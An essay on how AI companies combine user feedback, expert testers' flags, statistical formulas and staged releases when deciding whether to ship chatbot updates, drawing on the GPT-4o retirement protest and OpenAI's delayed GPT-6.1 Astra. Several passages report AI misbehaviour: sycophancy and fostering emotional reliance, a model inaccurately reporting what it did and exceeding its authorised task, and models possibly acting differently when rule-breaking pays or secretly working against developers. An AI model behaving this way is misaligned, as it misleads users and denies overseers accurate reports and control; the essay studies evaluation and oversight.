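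*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 13 per cent described depending on GPT-4o for work, and 27 per cent described a relationship with it. One person had lost a "partner in my creative business". Another had named the chatbot Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui". Some complaints were about competence. A user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a study of Japanese and English comments, found that the new version struggled with reasoning and contradicted itself.

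In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) followed the protest until March 2026 and collected 61,846 posts. Of these, 22,879 gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes, and each of those posts could count towards two categories.

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| Style and quality of conversation | 31% |
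| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Public value and ethics | 25% |
| Personal support and shared history of work | 11% |

The posts show that the protesters wanted more than compliments, but not what most users thought, because they came from only 6,270 accounts, under a hashtag that attracted people who wanted the model back. A language model sorted the posts, and the checks on its sorting are still preliminary.

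### A legitimate preference or a harmful attachment

On one reading, these people were defending a reasonable preference. They had learned how to get good work out of GPT-4o, or they enjoyed talking to it, and OpenAI took it away without notice. They didn't have to justify preferring it to a cleverer, colder model, just as people don't have to justify preferring a warm colleague to a cleverer, colder one.

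On the other reading, users were attached to behaviour that had harmed some of them. Wu notes that OpenAI listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. In November 2025, a member of OpenAI's technical staff called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" in a post he later deleted. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of GPT models, reports one researcher's warning that users' attachment is itself a safety concern, because a model built for emotional attunement can lead them to oppose its removal.

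That warning could be right, but it can't serve as a test, because if campaigning for a model counts as a symptom, no protest could be evidence in the model's favour. People also campaign to keep something good, as parents do when a school dismisses a good teacher.

The posts are consistent with both readings. One of Lai's users wrote that GPT-4o "saved me from anxiety and depression" and called it "my everything". That could have been written by someone the chatbot had helped through a bad year or by someone who had stopped seeing friends because of it. The protesters probably included both. The mental health crises that the New York Times documented don't show how many of the people who wanted GPT-4o back had come to harm.

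OpenAI could have learned more by withdrawing the model in stages. It could have chosen at random which subscribers lost GPT-4o in February and which in May, then asked both groups in April how they were sleeping, working and getting on with other people. If those who had already lost the model were doing better, that would support the view that it had been harming users. If they were doing worse, the company would have had to keep surveying them, because people can feel bad for a while after losing either a good thing or a bad habit.

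In its retirement announcement, OpenAI cited product improvements and low usage as its reasons and did not mention harm. Whatever its staff thought privately, the company did not publicly claim that experts had overruled users for their own good.

### What the argument from autonomy supports

One protester compared the removal of choice to a "tyrant parent" who yanks the plate away and says "I know what you want!" Lai found the language of rights in 28 per cent of posts that mentioned a loss of choice, against 15 per cent of other posts. The language of grief and friendship was not significantly more common in posts that mentioned a loss of choice. Many people evidently objected to how OpenAI made the decision as well as to what they had lost.

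The complaint contains two claims. The first is that users know their own aims better than a tester does, which is often true, though evidence can refute it in a particular case. The second is that users have the right to make decisions about their own work and the company they keep, even bad ones. Evidence about outcomes can't refute this second claim, but the claim is weaker for children, for people in a psychotic episode and for choices that hurt somebody else, and it doesn't by itself oblige a developer to run an old model forever.

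Neither claim supports releasing whichever version wins an A/B test. In such a test, a company assigns each person a version and then gives the winner to everyone, including those who preferred the loser. The users who received the flattering update in April 2025 hadn't chosen it. If autonomy is the reason for listening to users, it makes sense to let each of them choose, for example through the warmth settings OpenAI later added. Users can then have a tone that testers dislike without imposing it on anyone else.

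### Choices that people would not endorse

People may choose things in the moment that they don't want on reflection. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, illustrate this with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host could assume the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, when the guest is hoping somebody will move it out of reach. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably be right.

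Their mathematical model gives an internet user a thoughtful self, who knows how much is enough, and an impulsive self, who starts the next item whenever the last one was tempting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the thoughtful self wants five videos on average. Each wanted video is worth 2, and every video costs 1 in time. After each video there is a probability *p* that the impulsive self starts another without thinking. Once the thoughtful self has had enough, the person watches *p*/(1 − *p*) more videos on average, so

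length of visit = 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*)

value of visit = 5 − *p*/(1 − *p*).

With *p* at 0.5, the visit lasts six videos and is worth 4. If the company makes its videos more tempting and *p* rises to 0.8, the visit lasts nine videos but is worth only 1. If the company instead makes better videos, so that the thoughtful self wants eight, and *p* stays at 0.5, the visit also lasts nine videos but is worth 7. An A/B test that measured only the length of visits would show the same result for both changes.

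The thoughtful self decides whether to visit at all. If *p* exceeds five-sixths in the first case, visits have negative value and the person quits, after a period in which the company's figures kept improving. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the company wants only to make its users happy, so it can make this mistake without being greedy.

They wrote about streams of posts and videos, and a chatbot is only partly similar. A reply that ends with a compliment and an offer to continue may appeal to impulse, as a tempting video does. But the people who campaigned for GPT-4o over several months still preferred it after plenty of reflection.

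Reflection may not be enough either, because a product can change what people value. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) accept, as a partial solution, the proposal that an AI system should satisfy the preferences a person would have if they were better informed. This works for a runner who would change her mind about running if she knew she had a cracked bone, but not for somebody whose preferences have adapted to an addictive environment, because the new preferences are no better or worse informed than the old ones.

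They propose that a general assistant should meet the standard of a good assistant instead of matching its user's preferences. A good assistant understands the values behind a request and doesn't manipulate them. When a choice is hard, it helps the person make an informed decision without pretending to know the best answer. For the runner, this means explaining the risk, asking what the race means to her and letting her decide. On this view, her thumbs-up is information about whether the chatbot met that standard, not the goal itself.

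Both replies to the autonomy argument still leave the final judgement to the user, once they are calmer or better informed. Experts can help predict that judgement, but they can also easily abuse the idea by attributing their own taste to the user's better self. A developer has to check such predictions by giving users the missing facts or waiting a few weeks, then asking again. If the runner limps for two months and still says she would do it again, a tester who thought she would regret it was wrong.

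### Choosing between rival experts

Experts also disagree about what is good for people, as Jafari's three psychiatrists did, and the manager who has to choose between them usually isn't a psychiatrist.

Goldman asks how a lay person can reasonably choose between experts who disagree, and lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and assessments by third parties, signs of interest or bias, and track records. A manager may be unable to check the arguments but can still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. This is weak evidence that the first expert knows more, and a fluent speaker can fake it.

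Counting the experts on each side can overstate the evidence, because some may be repeating others. Suppose a tester calls 70 per cent of faulty replies faulty, but also 30 per cent of sound ones. If a reply is equally likely to be faulty or sound, one verdict of "faulty" raises the probability of a fault from 50 to 70 per cent. A second, independent verdict from an equally accurate tester raises it to about 84 per cent. If the second tester always repeats the first, the probability stays at 70 per cent, however many other testers do the same. Goldman shows that the same holds for a tester who only sometimes follows the first, provided they are as likely to do so when the first is wrong as when the first is right.

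Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that an opinion that depends on someone else's can still add evidence. For instance, when people choose carefully whom to follow, their choice gives an outsider some evidence about that person. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* doubts that lay people will reliably reach better-justified judgements by assessing the experts.

Goldman considers track records perhaps the best evidence of which experts to trust. Ordinary people can't calculate the date of an eclipse, but on the day they can see whether the astronomer was right. The runner can likewise find out later whether the physiotherapist was right about her knee. No later event shows whether a judgement of taste was right, but a manager can record how often each psychiatrist or tester correctly predicted what users would say after a month. That record is a fair test of anyone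 who claims to know what users really want.

### Testers and the developer's standard

Trained testers apply a standard that their employer wrote. Five testers who know OpenAI's rules by heart may each make a useful judgement about whether a reply breaks the rule against flattery. But if all of them were trained to accept that rule, their agreement is almost no evidence that the rule is good, because they would have agreed just as much if they had been trained to accept a bad one. The same is true of paid annotators who follow written guidelines.

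The employer also has its own interests. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. A developer may gain from a standard that keeps people talking, or from one that protects it from lawsuits by making the AI refuse too much, and its testers could apply either standard honestly and accurately.

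Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that everyone with a stake in such standards should negotiate them. They add that on questions of harm it may be right to give extra weight to the people most at risk, who often know most about the harm. For a rule on emotional reliance, those people would include users who had become unwell while talking to a chatbot and users who said it had kept them going.

Users' complaints can already correct a developer's judgement. In the post that announced GPT-4o's retirement, OpenAI acknowledged user feedback that ChatGPT needed work on "unnecessary refusals and overly cautious or preachy responses". It promised changes based on "the principle of treating adults like adults".

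## How an organisation can combine the two

A manager deciding on a release may have to weigh a tester's unease, a psychiatrist's objection, a good A/B test result and a few hundred user reports. The manager can use judgement or apply a rule the company set beforehand. Psychologists have compared these two methods since the 1950s, mostly on predictions about patients and students.

### Rules against intuition

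The American psychologist Paul Meehl began the comparison in 1954 with a book reviewing studies in which trained people and statistical formulas predicted the same outcomes, and the formulas did better. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) later pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found formulas about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, and people did in 6 to 16 per cent. The people's level of experience made no difference.

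The advantage of formulas over expert judgement is consistent but not large. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), which covered 67 studies of mental health practitioners, found formulas only "somewhat" more accurate. Where neither method is clearly more accurate, a formula is still easier for other people to check.

A formula doesn't have to be sophisticated either. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, tried to predict how teachers at the University of Oregon would rate 111 graduate students in psychology. He put each student's entrance test score, undergraduate marks and college's selectivity on a common scale and added them up. The total correlated 0.48 with the ratings, compared with 0.19 for the admissions committee's judgement. Weights fitted statistically to past students had a correlation of only 0.38 on new ones, because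 they partly reflected chance patterns in the data.

The committee's figure comes from 23 students, so its margin of error is about 0.4 either way. This example would prove little on its own, but many other studies support the same conclusion.

Dawes estimated that fitted weights need 15 or 20 past cases for each signal before they beat equal weights. A company with three signals would therefore need 45 to 60 past releases, which would take nine to twelve years at OpenAI's pace of about five major updates a year. The weights derived earlier from each group's squared error also need past data, because the company must first measure those errors. Until then, equal weights are a reasonable start.

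### Letting experts observe and a formula combine

The formulas still depended on experts. In a 1972 study by Einhorn, which Dawes retells, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, all of whom later died. The doctors recorded features of each biopsy and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the recorded features did predict survival. The formula had the advantage of weights based on real survival times, but it used only features the doctors had recorded.

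Dawes concludes that experts are "much better at selecting and coding information than they are at integrating it". This suggests asking chatbot testers for specific observations instead of an overall verdict. A tester might record whether the new version approved of a risky plan, whether it corrected a false belief, and whether it changed its answer when the user objected. A fixed rule would then combine these observations into a decision.

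A rule can also make an expert's own judgement more consistent. A formula fitted to an expert's past verdicts often predicts outcomes better than the expert does, probably because it applies the expert's usual standard without the lapses. Dawes reports this result for 26 of 29 clinical psychologists diagnosing patients from a personality test. Bank loan officers seemed to be an exception. When 43 of them judged which of 60 firms would go bankrupt, they were right 74 per cent of the time, against 72 per cent for the formulas that imitated them. But after a later analysis rescaled some lopsided financial figures, most of the formulas beat the officers.

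These simple formulas work when a higher value on each measure points towards a better outcome, whatever the other measures show. Users' approval fails this condition if a new version flatters them, because higher approval may then mean a worse model. A company that just added approval to its other scores would be rewarding the flattery. Somebody has to identify the kind of fault an update might have, because the formula can't. In April 2025 OpenAI had no measurement of sycophancy to put into a formula.

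Meehl also explained when to override a formula. Suppose a formula predicts from a professor's habits that he will go to the cinema tonight, but a friend knows that he broke his leg this morning. The friend should ignore the formula, because a broken leg will almost certainly keep the professor at home and is too rare to appear in the data used to build the formula. Similarly, if the new version of an AI system tells a patient to stop taking their tablets immediately, and engineers can reproduce the conversation, the release manager should stop the release whatever the total score is.

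People who are allowed to override a formula may find exceptions too often. Grove and colleagues found that clinicians did relatively worse against formulas when interview material was available, even though an interview is a good way to discover unusual facts about a patient. A company could allow overrides only for a specific fact that a second person has confirmed.

### A release decision in numbers

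Suppose that 5 per cent of a company's updates have a serious fault, and that its testers flag 60 per cent of the faulty updates and 15 per cent of the sound ones. Before anyone tries an update, the odds of a fault are 5 to 95, or 0.053. Flags are four times as common among faulty updates as among sound ones (0.60/0.15), so a flag multiplies the odds by four, to 0.21. A flagged update therefore has a 17 per cent probability (0.21/1.21) of having a serious fault.

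Then the A/B test gives a good result, as it does for 70 per cent of sound updates. If the suspected fault is one users enjoy, such as flattery, perhaps 60 per cent of updates with the fault also test well. The good result then multiplies the odds of a fault by 0.60/0.70 and lowers the probability only to 15 per cent. If the fault is one users would dislike, such as garbled code, perhaps 10 per cent of updates with it test well. The same result multiplies the odds by 0.10/0.70 and lowers the probability to 3 per cent.

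Whether to release an update depends on how much harm each of the two possible mistakes would do. Suppose that a delay does 1 unit of harm, that releasing a faulty update does 20, and that a delay always gives the company time to find the fault. If *p* is the probability of a fault, releasing does 20*p* units of harm on average and delaying does 1, so the company should hold the update whenever *p* is above 5 per cent. It should therefore hold the update if the testers suspect flattery and release it if they suspect garbled code.

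The table gives the probability of a fault for every combination of evidence.

| | If users would enjoy the fault | If users would dislike the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Flag, good trial | 15% | 3% |
| Flag, poor trial | 22% | 39% |
| No flag, good trial | 2% | 0.4% |
| No flag, poor trial | 3% | 7% |

With these numbers, the best policy is for the organisation to follow the testers' flag on faults that users enjoy, whatever the trial shows. On faults that users dislike, it follows the trial and holds back an update that does poorly, even if no tester flagged it.

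A vague flag such as "it feels off" leaves the company unsure which column applies. If users would enjoy 15 per cent of the faults that could have caused the flag, the probability of a fault after a good trial is exactly 5 per cent. The company should therefore hold the update unless it is at least 85 per cent sure that users would dislike whatever the testers noticed.

The calculation assumes that the flag and the trial result are independent among faulty updates and among sound ones, which may be wrong. Testers may find flattery easiest to notice when there is a lot of it, which could be when users like it best. If 80 per cent of the faulty updates that testers flagged went on to do well in the trial, a good trial result would raise the probability of a fault from 17 to 19 per cent.

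The decision also depends on how much worse a faulty release is than a delay. If it were only 5 times as bad, the threshold would be 20 per cent, and the company should release the update after a good trial even if its testers suspected flattery.

### What each procedure costs and catches

A company doesn't have to choose between obeying a flag and ignoring it, because it can use several other procedures to find out more.

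| Procedure | Main cost | Catches best | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking flag | Delays, mostly to sound updates | Visible faults that nobody has a test for | Rare faults and later harm |
| Targeted test after a flag | Expert time for labelling examples | The fault that the tester suspected | Any other fault |
| Expert rubric applied by a model | Writing the rubric and checking the model | Known faults, in thousands of conversations | Faults outside the rubric |
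| Delayed or outcome-based ratings | Weeks of waiting, and few replies | Advice that turned out badly | Mistakes that users never discover |
| Breakdown by user group | False alarms from many comparisons | Harm concentrated in one group | Harm that the group enjoys |
| Staged release | A slower launch, and harm to early users | Faults that users can see, even rare ones | Faults that users enjoy |

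If the company in the example held every flagged update, it would hold about 172 in every 1,000, including 30 of the 50 faulty ones. Five in six of the delayed updates would be sound.

A targeted test would shorten many of those delays. Suppose the testers suspect flattery and have a test that catches 90 per cent of flattering updates and wrongly fails 10 per cent of sound ones. The probability of a fault was 15 per cent after the good trial. If the update passes the test, the probability falls to 2 per cent and the company can release it. If it fails, the probability rises to 62 per cent and the company has good reason to start repairs.

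*AI Evals*, Hamel's guide for teams that build products on language models, explains how to make such tests. An expert reads at least 30 conversations and writes free-form notes on whatever seems wrong. An AI assistant then helps the expert search a pool of about 100 for similar problems. The expert does the early reading without the assistant because its guesses could bias what the expert notices. The team groups the notes into types of failure and builds a test for each important type. If a failure takes judgement to recognise, the expert labels 100 to 200 examples, and the team uses them to develop and check an AI model that does the judging.

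Hamel advises against writing a detailed rubric before reading any conversations. Reviewers working from a list overlook problems outside it, and their idea of a good answer changes as they read. The guide also recommends letting one domain expert make the final decisions about quality. This gives consistent labels, but Jafari's three psychiatrists would have produced three very different tests. A company that follows the advice should have a second expert label some of the same examples, to see how much the labels depend on which expert it chose.

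Once the AI judge works, it can apply the experts' rubric to far more conversations than they could read. On the narrow subject of suicide risk, the judge tested by Belli and colleagues agreed with clinicians about as well as the clinicians agreed with one another. But even low error rates matter when faults are rare. Suppose a judge catches 90 per cent of faulty replies and wrongly fails 5 per cent of sound ones. If a new version doubles the share of faulty replies from 2 to 4 per cent, the share of replies the judge fails rises only from 6.7 to 8.4 per cent. With 2,000 conversations for each version, this rise would only just be distinguishable from chance.

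Experts can also test a model on situations that rarely arise, and users can show what the tests should contain before anyone asks what they like. *The missing seat at the frontier team table*, a Microsoft Design article, describes an AI agent that warns staff about problems with sales orders. The test scenarios assumed that each problem affected one order. Research with users found that they routinely worked on several linked orders, where one approval affected the next, so the team could expand the scenarios to match.

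The same article describes a chatbot team that treated longer sessions as a sign of success. In interviews, the team learned that users stayed longer because they were confused and kept rephrasing their questions. The team started measuring whether people completed their task instead, and repeat queries soon fell by nearly a third. Microsoft's designers are arguing for more user research, so they have a reason to choose flattering examples, but the mistake is easy to make. Asking people a month later whether the advice worked would be better still, though those who had bad results may be the least likely to answer.

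Breaking results down by group can reveal harm that doesn't show up in the average, but it also produces false alarms. If a company compares two equally good versions in 20 separate groups, and each comparison has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64 per cent. Estimates for each group are also less precise, with a margin of error about three times as wide in a group with a tenth of the users. A company can limit both problems by naming in advance the few groups it is worried about, such as people who discuss medication.

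Staged release limits how many people a fault can reach. Suppose the flagged update with a 15 per cent chance of a fault goes to 5 per cent of users while the rest wait. The loss from waiting is 0.95 of a full delay, and the expected harm is 0.15 × 20 × 0.05 = 0.15. The total is 1.10, compared with 1 for holding the update back from everyone. A staged release is therefore worthwhile only if the early users reveal something that a test could not. They may well do so for faults like the ones in Claude Code, but users who enjoy being flattered will not report flattery as a fault. After the Claude Code faults, Anthropic promised gradual rollouts and "soak periods" for changes that might make the model less intelligent.

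Companies also release models in stages for other reasons. OpenAI at first limited GPT-6 Astra to businesses so that they could deal with security vulnerabilities, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026).

### Keeping score of flags

All these calculations depend on how often testers flag faulty updates (the hit rate) and sound ones (the false-alarm rate). A company can measure both if each tester writes down, before seeing any A/B results, what fault they suspect, how likely it is, and whether users would notice and mind it.

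The timing matters because the results could change what testers remember thinking. Dated notes would have shown what OpenAI's testers knew in April 2025. Testers should also record the type of fault, so that the company can score each type separately.

Some months later, somebody who hasn't seen the flags should decide which updates had a serious fault. This is hardest for updates the company held back, because no users tried them. If the company counts each of those as a fault avoided, its testers will look perfect. It can reduce this problem by running all its tests on every held update, including tests it develops later.

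Real releases include too few faulty versions to measure how often testers catch faults (the hit rate) and how often they flag sound versions (the false-alarm rate). Companies make many more candidate versions than they release, and testers could judge all of these, as well as versions with planted faults. If testers flag 12 of 20 versions with planted faults and 3 of 20 clean ones, the measured rates are 60 and 15 per cent, but the true hit rate could plausibly be about 40 to 80 per cent and the true false-alarm rate 5 to 36 per cent. With 100 versions of each kind and the same measured rates, the ranges narrow to about 50 to 69 and 9 to 23 per cent. Testers who know that someone may have planted a fault will probably look harder than usual, so these figures may overstate how well they normally perform.

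Hamel recommends that the team keep a running log of the errors it catches, with the fix and the likely damage avoided, and share it every week or month. This helps persuade colleagues that the work is useful. But if the log lists only catches, a tester who objects to everything will look like the best one on the team. If companies published false alarms alongside the catches, outsiders could judge whether an overruled warning had deserved more attention.

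An organisation also needs to keep a record of its automated scores. OpenAI (2026) corrected GPT-6 Astra's HealthBench results in the system card's change log on 22 September, nearly three weeks after the launch, because it had set up the earlier evaluation wrongly. A formula that included the original scores would have produced a precise result from faulty data.

### What OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra

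On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it would hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model meant for long tasks with little supervision. It had planned to add the model to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. Beaumont (2026) writes in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the company's researchers had raised the security concerns.

OpenAI also had measurements. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done, and it went beyond its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch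 Over Safety Concerns*, the Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, didn't name the evaluations. Outsiders therefore can't tell how serious the decline was.

The decision doesn't show whether OpenAI would block a launch on testers' impressions alone, as it promised in May 2025, because test scores as well as researchers' concerns counted against this launch. In the model's favour, NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that it had improved on "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets hard.

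A trial that measured only approval might well have favoured GPT-6.1 Astra, because a user who receives finished work and an inaccurate account of how the model did it sees a success. In the worked example, inaccurate accounts would belong with flattery, where a good trial result hardly lowers the probability that something is wrong.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, so customers waited only two to seven weeks longer than planned, depending on the intended date in October. The delay still mattered commercially. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes fierce competition for business customers with Anthropic, which was days away from its stock market debut, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. If OpenAI published both models' results on the two evaluations, everyone could see what the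 delay had achieved.

The day after the launch, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) set out a more formal process. A model needs a safety review to move from research to use by employees, and another to reach the public. The company has also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI admits that these requirements slow its releases. They deal mainly with what a model might do if it gets out of control, so they are only weak evidence of how the company would treat a complaint that a chatbot has become too agreeable.

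Releases have continued. *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), an account of an Axios report in the Brazilian magazine Exame, says that on 23 November OpenAI began giving ChatGPT users a version of another new model, GPT-6.2 Sol, for everyday conversation. Anthropic told Axios it had postponed a stage of training to strengthen safety.

A company can also claim more than its tests support. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* objects that OpenAI drew broad conclusions about GPT-6 Astra's alignment from the number of flags raised in routine simulated tasks. Few flags suggest that the model behaves well on routine tasks, but it may behave differently when it has more to gain by breaking a rule. The company still needs its testers to imagine those situations.

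### Delay, caution and commercial pressure

Giving testers a veto may slow development, though Microsoft Design argues that research can run alongside it. One team ran a quick user test early in a two-week work cycle and found that its designers had misunderstood how approvals worked, which saved weeks of redesign after launch. This approach works for problems that can be found early, but a tester who becomes uneasy the day before a release can only ask for more time.

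Delay can also do harm, because users keep the old version while they wait. OpenAI's October 2025 update, for example, did far better on the company's difficult mental health cases than the version it replaced. If a tester had blocked it for two weeks because it sounded cold, people in distress would have had the worse model for that time. For an update like that, releasing a minor fault may do less harm than the delay, and the 5 per cent threshold would be far too strict.

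A veto may also make testers too cautious, because they may be blamed for letting a harmful update through but are unlikely to be blamed for delaying a sound one. Suppose the testers in the example start flagging 80 per cent of faulty updates and 50 per cent of sound ones. Out of 1,000 updates, they now stop 40 faulty ones instead of 30, but they hold 515 updates in total instead of 172. At the costs assumed earlier, this extra caution raises the total cost of delays and released faults from about 572 to 715 units.

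Scoring testers on false alarms as well as hits gives them a reason to be selective. A company could also let a vague flag expire after a week unless someone has turned it into a checkable report or a test has supported it. The week should start only when engineers are available to investigate. Otherwise, a busy manager could let every flag expire by waiting.

The opposite worry is that managers will overrule a flag when a launch matters commercially. A formula offers little protection if they can change the costs in it. If a manager decides that this delay is four times as expensive as usual, the threshold rises from 5 to 20 per cent, and the flagged update with a 15 per cent chance of a fault goes out. The company should set the costs before it knows which update they will apply to. Anyone who overrides the result should have to write down why and predict what will happen, so that the company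 can check how often overrides are right, as it does with the testers' flags.

It also helps if the person who decides isn't responsible for sales. OpenAI says that its Safety Advisory Group may review release decisions and that a committee of its foundation's board oversees them, which gives those decisions some independence from the product teams.

Outside evaluators have even more distance. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes agreements that OpenAI signed on 16 November 2026 with four research organisations. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people inside the company for four months, checking whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but can't ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable.

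Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but thinks it falls short of Altman's September pledge to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Apollo can't publish what employees say in conversation unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, and evidence such as a tester's unease may exist only in conversation. But if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say that it refused.
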